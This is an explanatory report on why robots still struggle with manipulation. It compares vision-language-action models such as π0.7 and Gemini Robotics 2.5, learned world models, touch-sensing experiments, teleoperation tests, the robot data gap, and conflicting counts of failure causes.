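Training perception and action together can help even with rigid objects. In the earlier example of a gripper with 10 mm to spare on each side of a mug, a sideways error of 15 mm ruins the grasp, but the same error along the length of the fingers may do no harm. A vision program trained to minimize its average position error gives both directions equal weight. Training a network on the whole task favors accuracy in the direction that affects the grasp more. Sergey Levine and colleagues tested this in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2016), with tasks such as hanging up a coat hanger and screwing a cap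 onto a bottle. Their robot succeeded more often when they trained vision and control together than when they trained the vision layers only to locate objects.

For some tasks, though, people can write down a useful state for cloth. In 2010, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Berkeley had a robot fold towels by finding their corners. It folded all 50 towels in their test, taking more than 20 minutes per towel. A few corner positions were a good enough state for that job, although they wouldn't be for a shirt with sleeves and buttons.

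### How a VLA learns to act

Vision-language-action models are the main modern form of this idea. Physical Intelligence released one called π0.7 in April 2026. It builds on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, adding an "action expert", a network of 860 million parameters that produces movements (Ai, Amin et al., *π0.7*).

The training data consist mostly of recorded robot episodes. At each moment t, a recording holds the camera images and joint angles up to then, written o, an instruction and other context, written C, and the movements a that the robot made next. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

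maximize the average of log π_θ(a_t … a_t+H | o_t−T … o_t, C_t).

Here π_θ is the policy, T is how far back the robot can look, and H is how far ahead it commits to its movements. The formula has no term for the mug's position. If the network estimates that position internally, it does so only because the estimate helps it predict the movements.

Predicting a single best movement would cause problems when demonstrations differ. Suppose half the human operators reached around the left of the cereal box and half around the right. A network trained to minimize its average error would aim for the middle and hit the box. π0.7 avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, the researchers blend a recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise back towards the movement. To act, the robot starts from fresh noise, follows the learned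 direction in five steps, and ends up on one side of the box or the other.

Each calculation produces 50 joint commands, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then calculates again from newer images. A calculation takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one data-centre GPU, so the robot can react to changes several times a second.

Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failures and clumsy attempts. They labelled each episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot had made a mistake. At run time, they prompt the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. When they trained on progressively larger but lower-quality sets of laundry recordings, models trained with the labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse.

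Builders of such models can often fix a fault without deciding whether it lies in perception or planning. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) mentions a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. All three were handled in much the same way, by collecting demonstrations, retraining, testing, and using the remaining failures to decide what to record next. This is good practical support for the view that whether perception or planning is the bottleneck is a badly posed question. But it doesn't show that the failures had the same cause, and someone who knew the cause of each might need fewer new recordings.

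### What VLAs could do in 2026

π0.7 often succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at tasks from its training data. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them, Ai and colleagues put the rate at 60% to 80%.

In one test of π0.7, a pair of heavy industrial arms had to fold a T-shirt, although all the folding data came from smaller, lighter robots. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the heavy arms, controlled them remotely for three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. With only 30 human attempts, the operators' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 91%, so the two rates may not be as close as they appear. Operators of the small robots tend to approach the cloth with a tilted gripper, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which better suits the shape of the heavy arms.

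Google DeepMind released its own VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA. Its best-known result comes from working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, where Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives a success rate of 96% but says Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials or the pace of the work. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) cites Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, who credits a few weeks of extra training and says performance fell only slightly on the real line.

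If the 96% applies to each bracket, a run of twenty has no errors 44% of the time. A factory can cope with that if someone is there to correct the errors.

Other tests show that the abilities are uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates for single tasks alongside an earlier model's. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Helix 2.5, a model from the humanoid maker Figure, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never seen. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

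| Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Tasks from its training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or new pairings of task and robot | 60–80% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting brackets on Mercedes-Benz lines | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closing a toolbox lid | 93% (earlier model 0%) |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 75% (earlier model 29%) |
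| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 52% (earlier model 0%) |
| Helix 2.5 | Household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

Success rates are highest in places and on tasks that resemble the training data. Results are mixed for soft materials, where the argument for learned policies ought to be strongest. π0.7 folds laundry about as reliably as models specialized for it. But Gemini Robotics 2, the July predecessor of the Mercedes-Benz model, tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Such tasks evidently remain hard even when the robot doesn't need an explicit description of the state.

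### Models that predict instead of listing

A robot can plan without a list of facts if it can predict what its actions will do. A learned predictive world model is a neural network trained for this. A typical one has two parts. An encoder E turns the current image o into a long row of numbers, z = E(o). A predictor F then estimates the row that would follow an action a:

z′ = F(z, a).

Given a picture of the goal, the robot uses the model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, compares each prediction with the encoded picture, and carries out the start of the best sequence.

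Unlike in a planner's list of facts, no single number in z stands for "the cupboard is closed", so an engineer can't look up or correct that fact. On the other hand, the model can represent half-kneaded dough as easily as a mug. It also makes no closed-world assumption, meaning that it doesn't treat unlisted facts as false. Its mistakes are plausible but wrong predictions, such as a gripper closing on a mug and coming away empty when the real gripper would have held it. Small errors also build up, because each prediction becomes the input for the next.

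Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it moved unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. But it was sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked.

π0.7 uses prediction differently. A separate image-generating model receives the current camera views and a short instruction such as "open the fridge door", and paints a picture of how the scene should look a few moments later. The VLA then works out the movements that lead from the present view to the painted one. The robot doesn't compare alternative futures, so this is closer to a visual instruction than to a search. It takes 1.25 seconds on four GPUs, and the robot requests a new picture at least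 every four seconds.

The generated pictures help most when an instruction conflicts with patterns in the training data. π0.7's training data contained many episodes of moving food from the fridge to the microwave and none of the reverse. The model needed the pictures to succeed when it was told to move food from the microwave to the fridge.

### Where the perception problem goes

Learned policies don't seem to have removed the perception problem, since small changes to a scene can still make them fail. Two benchmarks from October 2025 modify LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many VLAs score above 90%. LIBERO-Plus changes one thing at a time, such as the camera angle, the lighting, the background, the layout of objects or the arm's starting position. Modest changes in the camera angle or the starting position cut success from about 95% to below 30%. LIBERO-PRO also swaps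 objects and rewords instructions, and some models that had scored above 90% fell to zero.

Geometry explains the sensitivity to camera angle. If someone slides the earlier camera, which has a focal length of 600 pixels, 5 cm to the left, a mug one metre away moves 600 × 0.05 / 1 = 30 pixels to the right in the image. From the old camera position, that image would have meant the mug was 5 cm further to the right. A policy that has learned a fixed link between image positions and arm positions will therefore reach 5 cm too far to the right, and the gripper has only 1 cm to spare. A camera on the wrist can correct part of the error as the hand approaches.

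A pipeline with an explicit world model makes the same mistake if its record of the camera's position is wrong, but an engineer can correct it by measuring the new position and changing a few numbers. The usual fix for a VLA is to train it on many camera positions. The perception problem is now inside the network, where it is harder to inspect.

The effect of the starting position suggests a different weakness, which is that demonstrations mostly cover the states that competent operators pass through. Once a policy trained on them makes a mistake, it may enter a state unlike any in its data, where another mistake is more likely. If the policy errs with probability ε at each familiar step and never recovers after its first error, the expected number of bad steps in a task of T steps is roughly εT²/2, as long as εT is small. Doubling the length of the task then roughly quadruples the expected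 number of bad steps. One remedy is to include recordings of failures and recoveries in the training data, as π0.7 does.

Some of the failures involve no misperception. When LIBERO-PRO replaced the target with an unrelated object, models still reached for the usual spot, and they made the same movements when the instruction was gibberish. They had memorized a motion for each scene. The VLA in the BEHAVIOR-Spatial tests did the same.

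More varied training reduces the problem. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. They also asked it to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish tub, the opposite of every example it had seen. Earlier models tended to sort as usual, while π0.7 mostly followed the instruction. The collapses of 2025 may therefore not describe the best models of late 2026, although the drop from above 90% on familiar tasks to 60–80% on new ones shows that some of the weakness remains.

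### The reply from the defenders of explicit models

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez see two obstacles to running a whole household with learned policies alone. One is that the current image rarely determines the state. Suppose a person puts a mug in one of three identical drawers and closes it. The image is then the same whichever drawer holds the mug, so a policy given only the current image opens the right one first a third of the time. More training can't help, because the image doesn't show where the mug is. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez say that treating images as if they defined the state "rules out a vast swath of applications". The right action depends on the history of what the robot has seen, or on a summary of that history such as a belief state.

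The other obstacle is the number of situations. They describe a robot's designers as working "in the factory", before anyone knows which home the robot will enter. The designers want the policy π with the highest value of

Σ V(π, w) P(w),

where the sum runs over every possible world w. A world includes the surroundings, the goal and the way things behave there. P(w) is the probability that a robot will meet that world, and V(π, w) measures how well the policy does in it. A policy that only reacts must leave the factory with, in effect, a solution to every problem it could ever meet. A planner can wait and solve the one problem in front of it.

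Household tasks make this worse because objects interfere with one another. Putting away a box of sugar may mean reorganizing a shelf, and the robot must not set anything down in front of the pantry door before opening it. If the right action depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A learner that treated each combination as a separate case would need examples of all of them. Ten detectors, one for each fact, need examples of only two cases each, and a planner can then combine their outputs. This is why Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez argue that several small modules can require exponentially less data than one large network. They accept that this takes more computation while the robot is working, and suggest storing solutions to common problems to reduce it.

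The argument about hidden drawers is sound, but it applies only to policies without memory. The counting argument is weaker because neural networks don't treat every combination as a separate case. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, although both trained on the same amount of data. The network was apparently reusing skills from one task in another, which is what Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez say modules are for. How far this reuse extends is an open question. If a robot has a 70% chance of completing each new task, it will complete a chore made of five of them only 17% of the time.

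### Memory and planning return

VLA builders have responded mostly by adding the missing abilities. π0.7 receives up to six past frames from each camera, taken a second apart, so it sees only the last few seconds. In March, Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system meant for tasks longer than ten minutes. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on tasks that are impossible without memory, such as retrieving an object from the correct closed drawer or putting each of three mugs on a coffee machine once. It did as well as or better than earlier models the company had trained specifically for those tasks.

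For longer tasks, a second model directs the policy. It receives the overall task, the camera images and a record of the steps so far, and writes the next step in words, such as "pick up the plate". Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a similar arrangement. On the Mercedes-Benz lines, a separate model called Gemini Robotics ER tracked the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. Harness VLA also uses a language model to direct a VLA.

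These systems still have no list of objects and properties, but one part chooses the next step and another carries it out. This partly restores the division that Brooks wanted to abolish, with sentences and pictures in place of logical symbols. Engineers can again replace one part and see how much the result improves, which weakens the claim that the question is badly posed.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on five kitchen tasks for which it had no robot data, including cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Asking for the whole task at once didn't work, but the robot did much better when a person coached it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used records of the coaching to train the upper model to give these instructions, and the robot did roughly as well without the person. Because a person had already worked out the steps for each task,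 the test doesn't show that the upper model could plan a new one.

The wording of the steps also mattered. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, Shi, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, recalls that the robot's success rate in an early air fryer experiment rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task.

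## The case that touch, hardware or data is the limit

The air fryer robot improved with the same arm and sensors, so neither can have been the main thing holding it back. Other roboticists think such cases are unusual. They expect a robot with good vision and a good planner to keep crushing and dropping things because it can't feel what it holds, its hands are crude, or it has had too little practice.

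### What a camera can't measure during a grasp

Once the robot's fingers close on the mug, success depends largely on force, which a camera doesn't record. Two fingers can lift an object of mass m only if each presses with a force of at least

N = m × g / (2μ),

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ, the coefficient of friction, describes how well the surfaces grip each other. An empty 350 g mug with μ = 0.5 takes 3.4 newtons from each finger. If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.2, it takes 8.6 newtons, and if it also holds 300 g of coffee, 16. From the side, the mug may look the same in all three cases. A robot could squeeze everything hard to be safe, but then it would crush a paper cup.

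Slip is hard to see in time to stop it, because a held object makes tiny vibrations as it starts to slide, before it visibly moves. Nerve endings in human fingertips detect these vibrations, and people tighten their grip without thinking.

Compliance, which is how far something gives when pushed, determines how much force a position error produces. Suppose a stiff arm is writing on a whiteboard, and each millimetre of extra depth adds 10 newtons of force. If the robot's estimate of the board's position is off by 1 mm, the pen presses 10 newtons too hard or loses contact. A stereo camera a metre away can easily be off by more than 1 mm.

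For more than 40 years, engineers have handled this by programming the arm to behave as if a spring held the pen, soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface. If the spring adds only 0.2 newtons per millimetre, the same 1 mm error hardly matters. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that the classical version of this method requires knowing a lot about the robot, the surroundings and the task. It works well for an industrial robot with one job, but nobody has managed to generalize it.

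### Brooks and Agrawal on force

Rodney Brooks, who once urged roboticists to do without world models, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that robots can't learn to use their hands from video. The essay responds to plans announced by Figure and Tesla to train humanoid robots on recordings of people doing chores. Such recordings show where the hands go but not how hard they press.

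He argues that machine learning succeeded in speech, images and text after engineers had worked out how to capture the right signal and prepare it for learning. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of telephone research into which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

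Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The videos show only one person, and she still manages to light the match using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand.

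Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company builds wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who explains that so many demonstrations involve laundry because folding a towel takes little force and only a simple pinch, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm.

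Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that for robots to work like humans, "we have to master physics", meaning force and inertia. Most learned policies control positions, so if the arm is heavy and stiff, small errors lead to hard collisions. The usual workaround is to move slowly. Agrawal compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely by creeping forward.

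Moving slowly limits the force that builds up before a robot reacts to contact. π0.7 moves most of its robots for at least 0.3 seconds before it calculates new movements from new images. A hand moving at 20 mm/s travels 6 mm in that time. If it has just touched something that pushes back with 10 newtons for each millimetre the hand presses in, the force can reach 60 newtons before the policy reacts, unless the motors or soft fingertips limit it. At 2 mm/s, the force would reach 6 newtons.

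Kuindersma thinks useful humanoids will have to control force directly, though he adds that many useful tasks don't require it. Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada told the magazine that her team was surprised by how far position control could go. Later bracket-sorting results from the Mercedes-Benz lines support her view. The same company's 40% success rate at sealing ziplock bags fits better with what Brooks and Agrawal expect.

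### The same policy with and without touch

The clearest test of what touch adds comes from the Toyota Research Institute. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) put a cheap pressure-sensitive pad on each finger of a two-fingered gripper. Each pad measures pressure at a 32 by 16 grid of points. The researchers trained policies on about 200 successful demonstrations per task and changed only the network's inputs. Every version used two cameras watching the scene, and some also used a wrist camera, the touch pads, or both.

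| Task | Wrist camera | Success without touch | Success with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a rigid block in a box | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Putting a straw through a cup lid | Yes | 43% | 65% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | No | 22% | 82% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | Yes | 50% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug in a socket | No | 15% | 47% |
| Inserting a plug in a socket | Yes | 33% | 50% |
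| Wiping a whiteboard | No | 22% | 72% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | Yes | 47% | 65% |

Touch helped a lot inside the bag, where the cameras could see nothing, but made no difference to placing a rigid block, which they could see well. The gains shrink when there is a wrist camera, so the two sensors seem to provide some of the same information. In the wiping task without a wrist camera, touch raised the number of trials in which the robot picked up the eraser from 23 to 48 out of 60, and the share of those pickups that ended in a clean board from 57% to 90%. A wrist camera without touch also reached 90% after pickup.

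The experiment used one robot, one kind of pad and one training run per condition. With 60 trials per condition, the small gap for plugs with a wrist camera could be due to chance, but the gains without a wrist camera are too large for that.

*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies on 3D-printed objects with springs inside, so that two door handles can look identical but resist turning by different amounts. On six tasks, policies that relied on vision had trouble noticing and reacting to contact, and versions with touch sensors did not do meaningfully better. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the sensors covered too little of the hand and that the policies had trouble turning touch readings into suitable movements. The second explanation concerns choosing actions more than perception.

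A network can be trained to get some of the information that touch provides from camera images. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that used touch readings in training but had only cameras at run time. It succeeded in 72.5% of trials on a real robot, compared with 50% for a policy trained on vision alone. When the researchers halved the brightness of the images, it succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 39% for the vision policy and 74% for one that kept its touch sensors.

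For other events, the camera is a poor substitute for touch. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot had to pick up a transparent tube. When its fingers closed on nothing, the robot tried again if it had touch sensing, but without it let the time run out instead, apparently because it couldn't tell that it had missed.

These results refute the narrow claim that robots mainly need better vision. They extend the broader claim that perception is the bottleneck to include touch, because contact force and slip are part of the state and touch is a way to estimate them. But Agrawal's point is only partly about perception, since a robot that knew every contact force exactly could still break an egg if its arm was too stiff or too slow to react.

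### The teleoperation test

The argument that hardware is the limit starts with hands. The parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that slide together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. According to Brooks, nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

Hardware has also been the obstacle before. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that researchers tried reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error, on walking robots long ago. With conventional motors, a robot would break whenever it made a mistake. Kim's group developed electric motors that give way under impact, and it became practical for robots to learn to walk by trial and error.

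Defenders of today's hardware reply that if a person can do a task by operating the robot remotely, seeing only what its cameras show, then the robot's body and sensors are good enough for that task. The autonomous version must fail for some other reason. Stanford roboticists made this point in 2008 by filming a robot called PR1 tidying a living room under remote control. Russ Tedrake calls current robots "incredibly capable" when people operate them and says that people who blame the hardware are making excuses.

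Successful demonstrations are better evidence of what a robot's body can do than failed ones. If operators succeed 90% of the time, the body must allow at least 90%, whereas a 40% rate may be due to the controls or the video link. Published success rates are rare, but some can be inferred from the Toyota experiment. Yang and colleagues recorded 1,396 demonstrations on their robot, of which 1,258 succeeded.

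| Task | Successful human demonstrations | Best autonomous policy |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a straw through a cup lid | 95% | 65% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 86% | 82% |
| Inserting a plug in a socket | 87% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 95% | 72% |

Most of the shortfall with the plug therefore can't come from the arm or gripper, and the shortfall with the bag is small. The comparison isn't a strict teleoperation test, since the people could probably see the table directly. If they discarded failed attempts before saving the data, their real success rates were lower than the recorded ones.

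In the shirt-folding test described earlier, π0.7 matched operators who were new to the heavy arms. The remaining 20% of failures could come from the arms, the controls or the operators' lack of practice, and the test can't separate these causes.

Teleoperation also cannot show whether perception or planning is the bottleneck, because the human operator does both. The operator recognizes the mug in a blurry image and decides to move the cereal box first. A more informative test would let people interpret the scene but leave the movements to software.

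### People and robots at the 2015 DARPA challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge came close to that version. In June 2015, the US defence research agency invited 23 teams to a mock disaster site in Pomona, California. Each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. The operators sat out of sight. On many teams, a person found the valve in the robot's sensor data and lined up a digital model with it, and software then planned the arm's path.

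Robots still fell over often, and only three completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-HUBO from the South Korean university KAIST, took about 45 minutes. Its designers had reduced the balance problem with hardware by putting wheels at its knees and feet, so it could kneel and roll on flat ground instead of walking.

Human help with perception was therefore not enough in 2015, which counts against the view that perception was the only serious limit. But this evidence is imperfect, because DARPA deliberately interrupted the main data link for up to half a minute at a time while the robots were indoors, so operators often worked from old images. Operator mistakes were also a common cause of trouble in the teams' own accounts, which Christopher Atkeson and colleagues later collected.

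The result is also a poor guide to the robots of 2026. Running Man, the Atlas robot that came second, was heavy and hydraulic and relied on hand-written balance software, while its electric successor can breakdance. Even so, Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably" when Quanta Magazine asked whether its humanoid, Digit, could handle any stairs or doorway.

### What the test leaves out

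A remote operator who takes ten minutes to load three plates has passed the teleoperation test, but nobody would buy a robot that slow. The robotics company Generalist says that delays, poor visibility and missing force feedback slow operators down. It reports that its GEN-1 model folds a box in 12.1 seconds, against about 34 for earlier models, and that GEN-1 can work faster than its human demonstrations. Operators' speed is therefore not an upper limit on the hardware's speed, but their slow success at a task doesn't prove that the hardware could do it quickly.

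The test also leaves out touch, because operators usually can't feel what the robot touches. Most of the tasks they can do are therefore ones that need only vision. Researchers then train robots on the same tasks, so the resulting success rates may understate how much touch matters in a kitchen.

Wear doesn't show up in a short trial. Suppose a finger joint has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking on each grasp. A demonstration of 50 grasps would finish without a break 99.5% of the time, but a robot that made 1,000 grasps a day would break a finger about every ten days. For a household robot, these breakages could matter more than a few extra percentage points in task success rate.

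With those exceptions, the test is good evidence that hardware isn't the main reason robots fail at slow, gentle chores with a gripper. It doesn't rule out hardware as the main cause of failure in fast, forceful or delicate work. Manipulation errors also made up most of the remaining failures in the VAP-TAMP trials, though such errors can come from poor grasp estimates as well as a poor hand.

### The 100,000-year data gap

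If the body is good enough and a human brain can run it, the robot's software may have had too little experience. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (*Science Robotics*), estimates that a person would take about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of experience and had taken slightly less than a year to collect. At that pace, he writes, robots would need 100,000 years to collect as much data as the language models have.

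The first figure is easy to check. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 13 trillion words in 100,000 years, or roughly 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. According to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026), the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens.

Goldberg doubts that other sources of data can fill the gap soon. Simulation works for walking and flying, but it is less reliable for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre in a simulated contact can decide whether a robot holds a glass or drops it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. He would rather put robots to work now, using conventional engineering where learning is unreliable, and let them collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years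 of data in four years of sorting parcels, though the data has little variety because the robots do much the same thing all day.

The argument's weakest assumption is that data collection continues at a constant pace, which has already proved wrong. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. In July 2026, Xiaomi (2026) described a model trained on 100,000 hours of data from handheld grippers, which people use like tongs. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours of first-person video. 易 (2026) reports in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA's GR00T 2 followed in November.

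| Data | Hours | Years, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2, remotely operated robots | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Xiaomi, handheld grippers | 100,000 | 11 |
| GR00T 2, first-person human video | 403,000 | 46 |
| Generalist, devices worn by people (April 2026) | More than 500,000 | 57 |
| Dyna Robotics, first-person human video | More than 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's figure for vision-language models | 877,000,000 | 100,000 |

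How long the gap will last depends almost entirely on how fast data collection is assumed to grow. At 10,000 hours a week, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. But Generalist's collection grew from 270,000 to over 500,000 hours in five months, and at that rate of growth it would reach 100,000 years in about five years. Neither forecast is reliable, and the second extrapolates from only two figures published by one company. If each recorded hour cost $10, a figure made up for illustration, the total would be about $9 billion, a large sum that the biggest technology firms could afford.

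Goldberg defines robot data as video combined with a robot's motion commands, so he could object that most of these hours don't count. By his definition, the GR00T 2 figure is 2.7 years. But the other kinds of data can still help. According to 易, adding more human video raised GR00T 2's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. On 50 tasks new to the robot, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations of each task.

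Generalist reports a similar effect on tasks it chose. Models trained from scratch succeeded 19% of the time on average, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. It also had better algorithms than GEN-0, so the gain from 64% to 99% isn't due to data alone. The company acknowledges that success rates on other tasks it tried were below 99%.

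Nobody knows whether a robot needs 100,000 years of data. A twenty-year-old can cook and clean after about 13 years of waking experience. Evolution gives people a head start, but robots that begin from a vision-language model have one too.

Generalist placed its figures under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but its own results suggest otherwise. It found that a model's prediction error L falls with the amount of training data D according to a power law,

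L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D_c and α are constants fitted to each task. If more data still reduces the error, data is still a limit. The exponent determines how expensive the improvement is. With α = 0.2, for example, halving the error takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data.

Roboticists remain divided over how far this approach can go. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether data will solve robotics. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes Daniela Rus and Tedrake arguing that robots can only learn to cope with messy surroundings from experience. Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park replied that systems without good models may work for a while and then fail suddenly. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist's essay about the debate, predicts that data will win "eventually", mainly because collecting it has become cheap.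 A complete kit with four arms now costs about as much as a single research arm once did. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects large-scale imitation followed by practice in simulation to win. That would require fixing the contact errors in simulators that worry Goldberg.

### A cause and the places where it shows

A shortage of data can cause failures in both perception and planning, so it isn't a competing explanation in the way that hardware is. If a network was trained on few examples of wine glasses, it will misjudge where a glass is, and the failure will look like bad perception. Planning was the bottleneck in the competition described earlier, where language models left out obvious steps, and training on corrected plans fixed most of these omissions in one simulator.

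So Goldberg can be right about the data gap even if others are right that perception is the bottleneck. Knowing which stage fails still matters because it shows what data to collect. For example, a robot won't learn to free its hand before opening a door from more pictures of glassware.

Some failures would remain even with unlimited data of the current kind. Video doesn't directly measure how hard a person squeezes an object, which is why Tedrake, who argued for data in the debate, also wants robots to have force and touch sensors.

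## Why counts of robot failures disagree

Researchers can look for the main bottleneck among perception, planning, touch, hardware and data by collecting failed runs, deciding what went wrong in each, and counting which cause comes up most often. Several groups have done this, and their results conflict. Perception accounts for 69% of the failures in one count and 4% in another, although both use tasks from the same benchmark.

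### Two counts from one benchmark

*EmbodiedBench* (2025) tests vision-language models in simulated homes and on a simulated robot arm. At each planning step, the model describes what it sees, reflects on its past actions, reasons about the goal and writes a plan. The researchers took 110 episodes that OpenAI's GPT-4o had failed and sorted the errors by stage. A wrong description of the image counts as a perception error, a mistake in reflection or reasoning as a reasoning error, and a fault in the plan as a planning error.

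In 60 failed household chores, 55% of the errors were in planning, 41% in reasoning and 4% in perception. The model often left out a step or tried something impossible. In 50 failures with the arm, planning errors made up 44% and perception errors 33%. Planning errors were the most common in both settings, but with the arm they led by five or six episodes, which could easily be due to chance.

Huang, Keoliya and colleagues (2025), in *ESCA*, found the opposite on the benchmark's navigation tasks, such as "navigate to the kettle on the stove". They inspected 60 tasks by hand and attributed 69% of the failures of InternVL-2.5, an open-weight model, to perception. When they gave the model a scene graph (a list of the relevant objects and how they relate) that other neural networks had extracted from the image, perception's share of the failures fell to 30%.

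According to the paper's introduction, "up to 69%" of agent failures come from perception, which is accurate for one model on one kind of task. In *Scene graphs as the interface between perception and action*, Sethi (2026), a co-author of the paper, extends the finding to robots and similar agents in general and concludes that "the bottleneck is seeing, not thinking". As support, he cites the best model's average success rate on EmbodiedBench, which he gives as only about 29%. But that figure is GPT-4o's score on the robot-arm tasks, where planning errors were the most common type in the benchmark's own count.

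Much of the disagreement arises because tasks differ in how much they require a robot to see. In the household chores, the model picks from a list of named actions. One of them, finding an object, always works if the object is in the scene, because the simulator locates it. The model therefore barely needs vision and has few opportunities to fail by misperceiving. GPT-4o completed 56.3% of the chores with camera images and 58.0% without them, whereas in navigation, removing the images cut its success rate from 57.7% to 17.4%.

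### Counts from real robots

The oldest of these surveys followed Amazon's first Picking Challenge in 2015, in which each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve items off a warehouse shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports how 25 of the 26 teams ranked six sources of difficulty. With 6 as the hardest, perception averaged 4.52, grasping 4.36, and planning and control 3.75.

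The teams' answers are opinions rather than counts of failures, and the problems they know least about may seem hardest to them. Nine teams said they had lacked skills in computer vision, compared with four for motion planning. The winning team used no motion planning at all. Correll and colleagues explain that the bins were easy to reach into and lightly packed, so a robot could manage by reacting to its sensors. They expected tightly packed shelves to be a different problem.

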